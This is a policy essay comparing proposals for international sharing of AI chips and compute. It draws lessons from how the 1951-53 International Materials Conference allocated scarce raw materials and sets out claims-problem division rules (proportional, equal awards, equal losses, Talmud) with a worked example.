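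Export controls can also be used for purposes other than their original one. *The Moonshot* (Leicht 2026) describes how the US government shut down Fable 5, then the leading AI model, in June 2026. By Leicht's account, officials were worried about cybersecurity at home and used export controls because no other tool was as strong at short notice. Allied users lost access as a side effect, which he says nobody in Washington had seriously considered.

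In Belfield's scheme, an international agency, rather than the supplier, assesses compliance. O'Keefe wants procedures that restrain the "unilateral impulses of more powerful member states". An independent finding would at least make a political exception visible, but it wouldn't prevent one, because the supplier's government would still issue the licence.

A second worry is that conditional access would speed up competition. Countries shut out of the scheme would have more reason to smuggle chips, make their own or find ways to train models with fewer. Members could buy chips for training, and some might become new competitors at the frontier. O'Keefe accepts that a successful Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken his plan unless China joined.

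Belfield replies that export controls already create these incentives. He judged in 2024 that smuggling was fairly small and Chinese self-sufficiency years away. His judgement about self-sufficiency has held up, since Phillips-Robins and colleagues put China's output of AI chips at 1 to 4% of America's in 2025 and expected 1 to 2% in 2026. His judgement about smuggling looks less safe, because Washington's concern about diversion prompted the new export rule of November 2026. He also argues that his agreement would be less harsh on China than the controls of the time, because it offers China a way to regain access to advanced chips. That offer has lost some of its value because Washington, as Leicht notes, has become hesitant about restricting sales to China.

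Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a clear lead for democracies would itself make AI safer, because a tight race pressures everyone to cut corners. This holds only if the leaders use the time for safety. The leading developers are mostly American companies racing one another, and a lead over China doesn't put any of them ahead of the others.

An agency could recommend withholding chips from a small importer, but it could hardly cut off the United States, which designs most of them. This is the most serious difficulty, because the threat would matter most there. O'Keefe says his plan works best if members regulate their own industries in good faith, and he admits they may not. The American reporting rules that Belfield took as a starting point came largely from a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

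Offering access to chips in exchange for AI laws could probably influence countries that import chips and have no leading AI developer, at least when chips are plentiful enough for permission to buy them to matter. It would have much less influence on the companies training the most powerful models. A narrower condition, that buyers guard their chips and prevent resale to China, has better prospects. Suppliers already want this, and inspectors can check a data centre's locks and inventory more easily than the quality of a country's AI law.

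### One cluster with several owners

Governments could own a cluster together instead of dividing chips. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) explains that this suits training in particular, because training costs the same however many countries use the model. The cost of running a model grows with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own. By pooling their money for training, countries can build a model that none could afford alone and that all can use.

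#### Belfield's allied partnership

Belfield proposes that the United States lead such a project with its allies and the main AI and chip companies. He names Britain, the EU's NATO members, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia as possible partners. They would contribute money, skilled people, energy and their parts of the chip supply chain. The clusters would be in the United States, under American security.

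He considers decisions by consensus, by one vote per country, and by votes weighted by funding, as at the International Monetary Fund. All of these could produce deadlock or leave the US outvoted, so he expects the US government to make the decisions after informing and consulting its partners. Allies could negotiate terms before joining and leave if unhappy. He compares this to the F-35 fighter programme, in which a country's contribution affected how much technology it received and how early it got its aircraft.

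Partners would be able to use the trained model, either over the internet or through a licensed company or agency that held a copy. Licensed organisations in member countries might eventually get hardware too, since the project could pass on its used chips when it moved to the next generation. The project would order a coming generation of chips because other buyers would already have claimed the current one. In time, chipmakers might sell their newest chips only to the project for a set period.

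This rule does divide chips, but it puts one claimant ahead of everyone else. Belfield acknowledges that it might reduce the number of leading AI projects from about four to one, and that this concentration would need strong oversight by Congress and the courts. He ranks the allied project above purely private or national ones for legitimacy and safety, but below both for feasibility. The amount of compute required supports his doubts about feasibility. He thought a training run of about 10^29 FLOP was possible by 2030. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, finishing that run in 90 days would take about 32 million H100-equivalents.

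#### A partnership without the superpowers

Abecassis and colleagues propose a joint project that excludes the United States and China. Its members would be "bridge powers", countries with skilled researchers and some computing power but too little of either to keep up alone. Each would contribute money, clusters, data or staff, and its rights to the resulting models could depend on how much it gave. Appointed managers would run the project under the oversight of member governments. Abecassis and colleagues leave the legal form and detailed rules to the founders.

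The founders would start far behind the United States and China. In October 2025, a public dataset credited the G7 countries other than the United States with about 79,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 1,079,000 for the United States and 231,000 for China. If the six countries had pooled all their chips for 90 days, they would have had about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly less than the training run in the earlier example. In practice they would have got less, because the chips were in different places. Belfield cites an experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train when the work was spread across locations. The experiment may not be a good guide to very large models, but one would expect slower links to lengthen training.

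The blueprint relies on five European "Gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 AI chips, by 2027. That now looks very optimistic, because Phillips-Robins and colleagues found in June 2026 that the European Commission had still not issued its formal call for proposals and nobody had begun construction.

#### Leicht's moonshot

Leicht asks what it would take for a group without the United States to reach the frontier and stay there. He estimates $500 billion over four years and about 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, or 750,000 a year, half as many again as in the UAE's preliminary agreement. His main items are:

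| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Subsidies and payments to keep public support | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Renting compute until the new clusters open | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Use of foreign AI coding agents | $3 billion |

Leicht warns that his numbers could be far off. They are much larger than those of Abecassis and colleagues, who project that in 2028 a leading cluster will cost about $21 billion and a leading training run $6.6 billion. The gap comes mostly from what each estimate counts. Besides a single training run, a frontier company needs compute for experiments, later stages of training and its own AI agents, and it has to start on the next model as soon as it finishes one. Leicht's approach is the better guide to a lasting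 programme, even if his total is rough.

The EU, Canada and Australia would form the core. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would join reliably, because Washington could offer any of them a better deal to stay out. Even the core might not hold together. France at first opposed the EU's joining Pax Silica, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*. Members would therefore commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure in advance and could not take it back. A leadership team would run the project like a private AI company, with a senior official from each government as liaison.

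The project would still need American-designed chips. Leicht suggests that if Washington blocked them, members could hold back chipmaking machines and materials that American companies need, in the hope that Nvidia would lobby for a settlement. He calls this a highly risky bet. He expects some readers to take the essay as a plan and others as proof that the idea is hopeless, and he ends by predicting that governments won't do it.

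### Time on American government supercomputers

Sofi (2026), in *Washington Built the AI Infrastructure AUKUS Needs*, makes a much smaller proposal concerning the Genesis Mission. President Trump created the programme by executive order in November 2025 to bring the Energy Department's supercomputers together for AI research. The order sets out in detail how American companies can use them, through standard research agreements with the department, but has one sentence on foreign partners, about exploring cooperation "to the extent appropriate". All 24 organisations that had signed up by December 2025 were American.

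Sofi wants Congress to offer similar agreements to Britain and Australia, America's partners in the AUKUS defence pact. The United States would pre-approve work on agreed priorities, such as autonomous vehicles and quantum computing. It would consider exploratory research case by case and notify Congress of very large allocations. The allies would accept monitoring and could not pass the results of their work to other countries. Models trained on their military data would stay under their control, and each agreement would have a termination clause.

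The machines already exist and belong to the US government, which could share time on them without asking a cloud company to give any up. Of all the proposals, this one also requires the fewest governments to agree, and they would have to agree to the least. But any hours given to allies would reduce the time available to other researchers. Researchers would also need security clearances, and the United States and Australia don't recognise each other's. Sofi reports Australian worries that political changes in Washington could interrupt access or weaken control over data.

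### What an advisory body could borrow

The Centre for Future Generations' *Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management*, written for Italy's G7 presidency in 2024, proposes an International Compute Governance Consortium that would share information. Of the proposed bodies, it is the closest to an advisory body. The G7 would back it, but any country could join, including China, and the members would govern it together.

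Under the Centre for Future Generations' proposal, owners of large clusters in member countries would report where the clusters are, how powerful they are, who uses them and for what. The consortium would publish a yearly account of the world's compute with a forecast of its growth. It would also study how compute is spread across regions and sectors, and write standards for its responsible use and distribution. The Centre sees this as groundwork for a possible later organisation that would control access. It doesn't say how strongly the standards would bind governments, and it doesn't ask the consortium to work out a share for each country from its findings.

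None of the eight proposals describes how to reduce claims that exceed the supply to entitlements that fit within it, then present the result to governments as advice. The International Materials Conference did this for metals and sulphur.

Existing proposals supply much of the rest of what an advisory body would need. The consortium's reports and Belfield's chip registry would show what compute each country has and what is coming. O'Keefe's proposal would let governments agree on common standards and check one another's conduct while keeping their own laws. Sofi's tiers would let small requests through quickly and reserve debate for large ones, and Leicht's national officials could take recommendations to the ministries that have to act on them. The body would still have to persuade supplier states and chipmakers to accommodate its recommendations. The negotiated export preferences that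 Phillips-Robins and colleagues mention are the most direct way to do this, but they are the least developed part of that plan.

| Proposal | Members | What they would share | Who decides | Legal force | What a member does in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phillips-Robins and colleagues: compute coalition | US and allied democracies | Data-centre construction; perhaps easier chip exports | Each government | No general agreement; separate deals | Speeds up building; may adopt security standards |
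| O'Keefe: Chips for Peace | US, allies and most states that accept the terms | Access to chips; benefits of AI | Members set standards and apply them at home | Standards not directly binding; expulsion cuts off chips | Regulates AI, shares benefits, joins export controls |
| Belfield: Secure Chips Agreement | Chip suppliers and compliant states | Permission to import advanced chips | International agency checks; members control exports | Binding, modelled on a treaty | Regulates AI and tracks chips |
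| Belfield: allied partnership | US, allies and companies | A joint cluster and its models | US government, after consultation | Negotiated terms; members may leave | Contributes money and resources; accepts strict security |
| Abecassis and colleagues: bridge-power partnership | Mid-sized AI powers | Clusters, staff, data and models | Managers under government oversight | Left to founders | Contributes money, compute, data or staff |
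| Leicht: moonshot | EU, Canada and Australia at first | About 3 million chips and one AI developer | Project leaders, with government liaison | Binding commitment of resources | Pays part of $500 billion and stays in |
| Sofi: Genesis access | US, Britain and Australia | Time on US government supercomputers | US government | Bilateral agreements with enforceable terms | Accepts monitoring and limits on transfer |
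| Centre for Future Generations: compute consortium | Any country, with G7 backing | Information about compute | Members jointly | Reporting duties; force of standards left open | Has cluster owners report capacity and users |

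## How the International Materials Conference allocated raw materials, 1951–53

The International Materials Conference was a response to the rush for raw materials after the Korean War broke out in June 1950. Industry in the United States and Western Europe was already growing fast, and governments now also wanted metal for weapons and stockpiles. Raw material prices in world trade rose by 60% between June 1950 and January 1951, according to the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation (OEEC), a body of Western European governments that lent staff to the Conference. The OEEC described the Conference's procedure in an appendix to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's *Work of the Organisation for European Economic cooperation* (1952).

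Allies were competing with one another for raw materials. The United States controlled about 80% of sulphur production and restricted exports to protect its shrinking reserves. According to the British government's *Economic Survey*, Britain got just over 80,000 tons in the first quarter of 1951 but needed 112,000, so the government cut supplies to most direct users by 30%. The Americans wanted Australian wool. Papers Past's *PROBLEM FOR CABINET*, a newspaper report from October 1950, put their request at 1.5 million bales, about 40% of the year's production, and said Britain also wanted a large quota.

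On 12 January 1951, the United States, Britain and France proposed a set of standing international groups, each covering one commodity or a few related ones. In each group, producers and consumers would recommend how to expand output, conserve supplies and share out the available materials. A month later, an MP asked Hugh Gaitskell, the British chancellor of the exchequer, what power the groups would have to enforce their decisions. "They have no power except to make recommendations to Governments," he replied (Hansard, 1951). Another MP asked whether success would depend on each country's domestic controls. Gaitskell said that, as far as he knew, Britain already controlled its scarce materials.

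### Seven committees and a Central Group

The three sponsors set up a Central Group to serve the commodity committees. Norway's ambassador told the US secretary of state that his government preferred to limit the group to the sponsors, according to the State Department's memorandum of their conversation, *Raw Materials Organization* (1951). The sponsors nevertheless invited Australia, Brazil, Canada, India and Italy, along with the OEEC and the Organisation of American States. Edwin Gibson, an American, chaired the group until October 1951, when Viscount Knollys of Britain replaced him, according to *International Materials Conference* (1952) in the journal *International Organization*.

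The Central Group could create a committee by a two-thirds vote and choose its first members. After that, it had no authority over the committee, and a government that disliked a recommendation could not appeal to the Central Group. Each committee set its own procedure, could add members, and reported directly to governments.

There were seven committees:

- copper, zinc and lead
- sulphur
- tungsten and molybdenum
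- manganese, nickel and cobalt
- cotton and cotton linters (the short fibres left on the seed)
- wool
- pulp and paper

Each committee had 11 to 16 member countries, which the sponsors and the Central Group chose because they were large producers or consumers. These members usually accounted for 80 to 90% of production and consumption outside the communist countries. Limiting membership kept the meetings small enough to work but left out many minor consumers, so every committee let non-members come and state their case. Some non-members received shares. Israel had no seat, but member countries accepted a recommendation that it receive 100 tons each of copper and zinc in the second quarter of 1952, according to JTA's *International Materials Conference Allocates Copper for Israel* (1952).

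The committees settled procedural questions by simple majority but sought unanimity on recommendations. If they failed to reach it, they could send governments a majority report, with the minority's views attached if the minority asked. They kept most of their documents confidential, even from one another and from the Central Group. Delegates could therefore discuss their countries' stocks and military needs fairly freely, but outsiders had little means of checking whether a committee had treated everyone alike.

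### From questionnaire to recommendation

A committee began by sending questionnaires, sometimes to as many as seventy countries. The copper committee first met on 26 February 1951 and agreed on its questions within about a month. It asked governments for their production and requirements in 1951 and 1952, their imports and exports, any controls they had imposed or were considering, and what they would need to produce more. According to a Conference statement of 8 April reprinted in Hansard, replies were due by 23 April, and the committee hoped to have reviewed them by early May. Its first allocation covered the quarter that began in October, seven months after the first meeting, even though a preliminary review in April had already looked at the size of the deficit.

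Some of this time went into making the figures comparable, because countries defined the same material differently and some had trouble filling in the forms. K. J. Holyoake, New Zealand's minister of agriculture, described these problems in *The International Materials Conference* (1952), an article in the Papers Past archive. New Zealand sat on the sulphur committee because it needed sulphur for fertiliser. That committee repeated its questionnaire at the end of every quarter, and Holyoake thought the answers became more complete and reliable during 1951.

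The committee made an interim allocation before it had good data, and improved its method later. The interim allocation gave New Zealand 13,125 tons. Holyoake dated it to the first quarter of 1951, but the committee first met in March, and the OEEC's table of allocations starts with the third quarter. He may have been counting a provisional arrangement that the OEEC left out.

#### Defence, stockpiles and civilian use

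A government could claim metals for defence, strategic stockpiling and essential civilian consumption, according to *International Materials conference* (1954), a later note in *International Organization*. The committees treated claims for each use differently.

The committees accepted what governments said they needed for military production and subtracted it from the expected supply before dividing the rest. Some members suggested that governments should have to justify these figures, but the committees did not adopt the idea. The lack of checking was a weakness, because a ministry that wanted more nickel had a reason to describe as much of its demand as possible as military. In January 1952, American and British officials were still discussing a uniform way to measure military requirements.

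The committees used what the OEEC called a "rough and ready" rule for stockpiles and working stocks. If a country's request looked reasonable, they allowed it a small percentage on top of its normal consumption. By the spring of 1952 they had stopped allowing this addition for copper, zinc and nickel.

The committees calculated each country's civilian share starting from its consumption in an agreed past period. A country whose factories had been idle in that period would therefore have a low base for as long as the scheme lasted. The committees could adjust the figures for special circumstances, and they learned to hold back part of the supply for later corrections. For the materials they declared scarce, production covered only 70 to 90% of what consumers needed, so most countries could expect less than they had asked for.

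Australia, for example, used 35,000 tons of copper in 1950 and expected to need 41,000 in 1951. The conference allocated it 8,940 tons for the last quarter of 1951, or 35,760 a year. This was 2% more than it had used in 1950 and 13% less than its estimated need for 1951. According to Australia's Hansard (1951), the minister for supply told parliament that his delegation had "fought like tiger cats" for a higher figure, and that other nations would have gone short if Australia had received everything it wanted.

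#### Agreement on a formula

Before each quarter's allocation, the sulphur committee invited countries to argue their cases in writing and in person, and most did. A sub-committee on distribution then applied a formula. The sub-committee had grown to include every member of the committee, presumably because they all wanted to be present when the formula was discussed.

Late in 1951 some members reopened debate on the formula. After the committee rejected several proposals, a working party from the United States, Belgium, South Africa, West Germany and Switzerland drafted a new proposal for the first half of 1952. Nine of the 16 members recommended it to their governments, among them New Zealand, Canada and South Africa. Britain, India and three others passed it on without a recommendation. Australia and Sweden said they could not recommend it but sent it to their governments for consideration.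 Every government eventually accepted the plan, some with reservations.

Holyoake reasoned that because the committee could only recommend, each schedule had to be reasonable enough for governments to accept voluntarily. He wrote that they always did, though by his own account seven of the 16 delegations would not endorse the formula in the 1952 vote. A delegate who disliked the plan could let it go forward without promising anything, and his government could then accept it with reservations. A binding agreement would probably have forced some of these governments to choose between signing and refusing.

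#### What a government did with its allocation

The Conference owned no metal or sulphur, so a country whose claim succeeded received an allocation figure but no materials. A note to a British table in Hansard defines an allocation as an "entitlement for consumption and stockpiling in the given period", which the country could meet from imports and home production. A country that mined copper therefore had to count its own output against its share.

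Each government then had to find the goods and divide them at home. In Britain, an interdepartmental committee under a minister split scarce materials among departments and the main groups of industrial users, and the departments enforced the split through licences and other controls, according to Hansard (1951). The committee covered sulphur, among other materials. Australia did much less: two private companies imported copper for all Australian industry, and the government provided import licences and, if necessary, dollars. The minister told the Australian parliament that the government exercised no other control.

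### How closely supplies matched the shares

In November 1951 the British government published a table comparing its allocations with what it had received in the third quarter and what it expected to receive in the fourth. The fourth-quarter forecasts were made about halfway through the quarter.

| Material | Quarter of 1951 | Allocated (tons) | Available or expected (tons) | Share of allocation |
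|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulphur | Third | 106,300 | 103,800 | 98% |
| Sulphur | Fourth | 102,300 | 102,300 | 100% |
| Copper | Fourth | 91,960 | 83,900 | 91% |
| Tungsten | Third | 695 | 653 | 94% |
| Tungsten | Fourth | 690 | 700 | 101% |
| Molybdenum | Third | 515 | 478 | 93% |
| Molybdenum | Fourth | 538 | 578 | 107% |
| Nickel | Fourth | 5,088 | 5,088 | 100% |

Britain's cobalt allocation was 329 tons. Home production would supply 265 tons, and Britain was still trying to buy the rest. The online Hansard also gives a zinc allocation of 60,250 tons, with only 530 expected. This is almost certainly a transcription error, because a supply of less than 1% of the allocation would have been a national emergency, and a separate answer in Hansard (1951) shows that Britain held 35,700 tons of zinc metal and 64,000 tons of zinc concentrates at the start of that November. The correct figure is unknown,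 so zinc is best left out of the comparison.

The molybdenum figures suggest some of the shortfalls were only delays. Britain was 37 tons short in the third quarter but expected 40 tons more than its allocation in the fourth. The OEEC had seen similar gaps in molybdenum that quarter and hoped later shipments would fill them. It was more worried about copper and zinc because the tonnages were much larger, and it reported in May 1952 that countries were finding those allocations hard to fill.

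Australia had this trouble from the start. In October 1951 its minister for supply said importers were having considerable difficulty finding sellers who would accept orders within the quota. An Australian official in London was negotiating for about 3,000 tons from the Belgian Congo, 3,000 from Canada, and 8,000 to 12,000 that the British Ministry of Materials might release from Rhodesia.

#### Why sulphur was easier than copper

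The OEEC called most allocations a "hunting licence". The committees did not match a country's tonnage to particular mines or its usual suppliers, and they did not account for differences in price or shortages of foreign currency. A producing country could also have promised the same metal to another country under a bilateral trade agreement.

Sulphur was the main exception. Most of it came from the United States, where the Office of International Trade followed the Conference's recommendations when it distributed exports, so a country with a sulphur allocation could usually buy that sulphur. This probably explains much of the difference between Britain's 98% for sulphur and 91% for copper, though one country's results over two quarters can't prove it. Advanced AI chips are closer to sulphur than to copper in this respect, because their export often depends on American licences.

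#### Who got how much

The OEEC's table of allocations also shows how the copper committee adjusted shares when supply changed:

| Copper, thousand metric tons | Fourth quarter 1951 | First quarter 1952 | Second quarter 1952 | Change between the two 1952 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 333.7 | 366.0 | 355.6 | −2.8% |
| United Kingdom | 91.6 | 100.0 | 97.2 | −2.8% |
| West Germany | 47.1 | 51.0 | 49.5 | −2.9% |
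| France | 36.4 | 38.0 | 36.9 | −2.9% |
| Canada | 27.5 | 31.5 | 30.6 | −2.9% |
| Italy | 24.2 | 24.5 | 23.8 | −2.9% |
| All countries | 677.1 | 744.6 | 723.6 | −2.8% |

When the total fell in the second quarter of 1952, every large consumer lost almost exactly the same proportion, with the United States taking the same percentage cut as Italy. The committee seems to have fixed the shares for the half-year and applied them to a smaller quantity.

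Allocations changed much less evenly at the start of 1952. The total grew by 10%, but Canada's allocation rose by 15% and Italy's by 1%, while Sweden's fell by 4%. The committee must have revised either the bases or its treatment of particular claims.

Nickel allocations shifted towards the United States, the largest military power. The American share rose from 63% in the last quarter of 1951 to 68% in the next, and the American allocation grew by 3,261 tons. West Germany's allocation fell by 13%, although the total available had grown by 8%. Giving defence claims priority would have this effect, but the OEEC didn't break the figures down by use, so other explanations are possible.

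In its first-year report, the Conference wrote that countries had mostly carried out the allocations as planned. The British figures support this, but the Australian and OEEC evidence on copper suggests that the report was too optimistic. None of these sources compares each country's actual consumption with its allocation over the whole life of the scheme.

### Wool, Chile and the limits of agreement

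The Conference's clearest failure was wool. In March 1951, according to Hansard, the British government said that only international action could relieve the shortage. The United States asked Australia to accept an allocation scheme. On 5 April, three days after the wool committee first met, Australia's commerce minister announced that his government had refused. It would not give up its wool auctions unless there was a general war, according to *International Materials Conference* (1951), an earlier note in *International Organization*.

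Australia had practical reasons to refuse. It sold its wool at auction, which is hard to combine with a price ceiling or fixed quantities for each buyer. The wool committee concluded that a ceiling would require exporting governments to take over the whole season's wool and resell it. Wool also earned a large part of the exporters' foreign currency, so a lower price would have hurt them much more than it would have hurt a country for which wool was one export among many. One exporter suggested that if wool prices had to be stable, importers should stabilise the prices of the manufactured goods they sold to wool producers.

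By then the shortage was easing anyway. The US Department of Defense cut its estimate of the wool it needed by 15%, American buyers bid less, and Australian prices fell by 20%. The committee met for most of April to August and considered both planned distribution and price controls. It then announced that it had no agreed recommendation, in a statement printed in *DISPOSAL OF WOOL* (Papers Past). Its members could not even agree on what the statistics implied for the coming season.

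Chile, a major copper producer, accepted allocation only in part, keeping the right to sell 20% of the output of its large mines and all the output of its small ones outside the scheme. In return, it agreed to take the Conference's recommendations into account for those sales as far as practicable. The other members evidently preferred having most of Chile's copper in the scheme to having none. The exception also gave Chile a reason to produce more, although the OEEC doubted it would have much effect in the long run.

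The committees had little success with prices. The tungsten committee arranged a floor and a ceiling for spot sales in the third quarter of 1951, with a reservation by Brazil, but later dropped both limits. To encourage new mines, it also drafted long-term contracts guaranteeing producers a good price, but shelved them after some producers objected. The copper committee discussed rewarding countries that invested in new production, but preferred to judge each case on its merits and pointed out that any benefits would come only after the Conference had ended.

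### Bargains outside the committees

The largest members also traded scarce materials directly. On 7 January 1952, British and American officials met in Washington to discuss steel, tin, aluminium and copper. The British officials included Lord Knollys, who by then also chaired the Conference's Central Group. *Memorandum by the Deputy Administrator for International Materials Activities (Ticoulat)* (1952) records the conversation.

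Britain wanted 900,000 tons of steel, or the equivalent in ore or scrap, for the last three quarters of the year. The Americans asked for other metals in exchange:

- **Tin:** Britain offered 20,000 tons at $1.25 a pound. The Americans had hoped for 25,000 and thought the price unreasonable. The British negotiators agreed to recommend $1.18 for the first half of the tin and to settle the price of the rest later.
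- **Aluminium:** Britain offered an extra 7,000 tons, which the Americans called unacceptable given the amount of steel it wanted. The British said they would see whether they could provide 5,000 tons a quarter.
- **Copper:** The Americans asked for at least 5,000 tons from Rhodesia. The British said their own copper position was critical but agreed to look at it again.

The Conference had no committee for steel, tin or aluminium, so most of this bargain did not interfere with its work. But the copper committee had already set both countries' shares. A transfer of 5,000 tons would have reduced Britain's allocation for that quarter by 5% and increased the American one by a little over 1%. The memorandum doesn't mention the copper committee. Two governments could thus use a recommended share as a starting point and then change it by trading. This is reasonable if both gain, but a small country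 with nothing to trade can't do it.

American officials also had to consider opinion at home. Manly Fleischmann of the Defense Production Administration warned the British that political pressure would start as soon as Washington allocated them steel while American users were short. Many of those users couldn't have used more steel, because they also lacked copper and aluminium, but he expected the public to conclude that exports to Britain were shutting American factories. He wanted British metals partly to help him defend the steel exports.

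Congress could have ended American cooperation. The government's powers over defence production depended on a law that was due to expire on 30 June 1952. Congress extended it two days before the deadline, after heavy lobbying by business interests. The amendments weakened the controls on prices, wages, rents and credit but left the provisions on allocating materials largely unchanged. President Truman said that the United States could therefore continue to work through the Conference, in a statement published by the Truman Library (1952). Because the scheme relied on American licensing, it had depended on an election-year vote in which the other member countries had no say.

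### The winding-up

The Conference wound down one material at a time. A committee whose commodity was no longer scarce could become a "stand-by" committee, which watched the statistics and met again if necessary. The cotton committee went on stand-by in the second half of 1951, after a better crop, and became active again for a while when estimates of the crop conflicted.

By November 1952, the committees for wool, cotton, and pulp and paper had closed, and the Conference had stopped allocating zinc and newsprint. A British minister told Parliament that it was still allocating copper, sulphur, tungsten, molybdenum, nickel and cobalt (Hansard, 1952). Sulphur was also becoming easier to find. In October, the Conference distributed an extra 29,800 tons among nine countries because some exporters had more to sell, The Press' *MORE SULPHUR FOR N.Z* (1952) reported. The Conference's published reports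 on its operations run to 30 September 1953, and it issued a press release as late as 30 December that year.

The sponsors intended the Conference to be temporary from the start, and gave it a temporary budget and organisation. This made it easier to join, since any share a government disliked would probably not last long. It also made the Conference poorly suited to increasing supply, because a new mine takes years to open.

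### How much the Conference achieved

Falling demand explains much of the improvement in the markets. Raw material prices peaked at about the time the Conference began work, and the OEEC allowed that the Conference's creation might have calmed buyers. But it attributed the fall largely to the United States, which had controlled the prices and use of raw materials at home and slowed its purchases for stockpiles. The annual growth of European industrial output also slowed, from 15.1% in the last quarter of 1950 to 3.6% in the last quarter of 1951.

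Prices also fell sharply in markets that the Conference never tried to allocate. With the first half of 1950 as 100, the price of Australian wool fell from 279 in March 1951 to 77 a year later, and that of Malayan rubber, which had no committee, fell from 343 to 174. Over the same twelve months the price of copper in Belgium rose from 126 to 142, even though the Conference began allocating copper in October 1951. These are official prices, and controls may have kept copper below what buyers would have paid. The figures are not evidence that the allocations brought prices down.

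Copper is a better test of the procedure than wool because it remained scarce. Governments accepted shares of it for at least a year, even though many could have used more. Weaker demand elsewhere in the economy probably made this easier, but the shares must still have been valuable, because ministers fought hard over them.

In *The International Materials Conference in Retrospect*, the American economist H. H. Liebhafsky (1957) contrasted the Conference's policy of "equitable distribution" with one of "exporting as little, importing as much as possible". Writing in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, he considered whether Adam Smith's exception to free trade, that a country may restrict trade to protect an industry it needs for defence, was still a good guide to policy. During the Korean emergency, the United States had committed itself to defending its allies as well as itself, and to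 freer trade in the long run. Keeping materials from those allies for its own defence would have weakened the countries it was arming. Liebhafsky also noted that the American economy was close to full employment, so large new demands might require new mines and factories. Until these opened, officials would have to restrict less essential uses, unless the government let higher prices do so.

The Conference should be judged against what governments would have done without it, and sulphur gives the best indication. Under American export controls alone, Britain got just over 80,000 tons in the first quarter of 1951, about 71% of what it needed. In the third quarter, with an allocation from the Conference, it had 103,800 tons available, almost 30% more. The two figures may not cover the same kinds of sulphur, and American production or British policy may have changed in between, so we can't attribute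 the whole increase to the Conference. But the Conference did give Britain a way to argue for a larger share, and the American office that controlled the exports was willing to use the resulting allocation.

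## How shares can be calculated

The International Materials Conference started from each country's past consumption, after setting aside the metal that governments said they needed for defence. A body that divided AI chips could choose from several other formulas, and the choice might matter as much to a country as the size of its claim. Economists call dividing a resource that is too small to meet every claim a claims problem. *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems* (Thomson, 2014) traces the formal study of such problems to a 1982 paper by O'Neill, though courts and scholars had argued over them since antiquity.

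Suppose n governments claim c₁, c₂, …, cₙ, and the supply S is smaller than the sum of these claims. A rule is a formula that turns the claims and the supply into entitlements x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, one for each government. The entitlements must add up to S, and each must be between zero and that government's claim, inclusive.

### Four rules and one example

In an invented example, a group of allies expects 600,000 chips, all of one type. Government A claims 500,000, B claims 300,000 and C claims 200,000. The claims total a million, so the group is 400,000 chips short.

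Under the proportional rule, each government gets the same fraction of its claim, xᵢ = λcᵢ, where λ is the supply divided by total claims. Here λ is 0.6, so A gets 300,000, B 180,000 and C 120,000. The usual argument for this rule is that every unit claimed should count the same, whoever claims it.

Constrained equal awards gives every government the same quantity, except that none gets more than it claimed: xᵢ = min(cᵢ, λ). The body sets λ so that the entitlements add up to the supply. In the example, each government gets 200,000, which is all that C asked for.

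The constrained equal losses rule divides the shortage equally instead of the chips. Government i receives xᵢ = max(cᵢ − λ, 0), where cᵢ is its claim and λ is the equal loss. Here each government receives about 133,000 fewer chips than it claimed, which leaves A with 367,000, B with 167,000 and C with 67,000.

The Talmud rule comes from a case in the Babylonian Talmud in which a man dies owing 100, 200 and 300 to three creditors. If he leaves 100, they split it equally. If he leaves 300, they get 50, 100 and 150, which is proportional to their claims. But if he leaves 200, they get 50, 75 and 75, which is neither equal nor proportional. Aumann and Maschler (1985), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud*, found one rule that produces all three divisions.

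Aumann and Maschler started from another Talmudic passage, in which two people hold a garment and one claims all of it while the other claims half. The second person has conceded half the garment, so they split only the disputed half equally and end up with three-quarters and one-quarter. Aumann and Maschler proved that every claims problem has exactly one solution in which each pair of claimants divides its combined total by the same rule.

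To find that solution, the body compares the supply with half the total claims. If the supply is smaller, the body applies equal awards to the half-claims. If it is larger, every government gets half its claim, and the body applies equal losses to what remains. In the example, the half-claims use up 500,000 chips. A gets the remaining 100,000, because that still leaves it 150,000 short of its claim, the same as B. A therefore receives 350,000, B 150,000 and C 100,000. This division passes the garment test for A and B, who have 500,000 between them. B claims only 300,000 of that, so it concedes 200,000 to A, and they split the other 300,000 equally.

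The table gives the rounded entitlements of A, B and C in thousands of chips. It also covers two variations, one with half the supply and one in which C doubles its claim.

| Rule | Supply of 600 | Supply of 300 | Supply of 600, C claims 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 300 / 180 / 120 | 150 / 90 / 60 | 250 / 150 / 200 |
| Constrained equal awards | 200 / 200 / 200 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 200 / 200 / 200 |
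| Constrained equal losses | 367 / 167 / 67 | 250 / 50 / 0 | 300 / 100 / 200 |
| Talmud | 350 / 150 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 250 / 150 / 200 |

Equal awards favours small claimants, while equal losses favours large ones. When the supply halves, C gets nothing under equal losses, while A still gets half its claim. The Talmud rule is close to equal losses when chips are fairly plentiful and the same as equal awards when they are very scarce. Aumann and Maschler suggest that it switches because creditors who get more than half their money think about what they lost, while those who get less write off the debt and are glad of anything they recover. A finance ministry may not think about chips this way.

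Thomson reviews several experiments on which rule people consider fair. In one, a large majority chose the proportional rule over equal awards and equal losses. In another, where people bargained for real money, the results came closer to equal awards. People also leaned towards proportional division for investors in a bankrupt firm, but towards more equal division for pensioners whose promised pensions had become unaffordable. Allies could disagree in the same way if some see chips as a return on investment and others see them as a basic need.

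### Exaggerated claims

Suppose C needs 200,000 chips but claims 400,000. Under the proportional rule, its entitlement rises from 120,000 to 200,000, which is everything it needs, and A and B lose 80,000 between them. The same lie gets C 200,000 under equal losses and the Talmud rule. Under equal awards, C gains nothing because it gets 200,000 either way.

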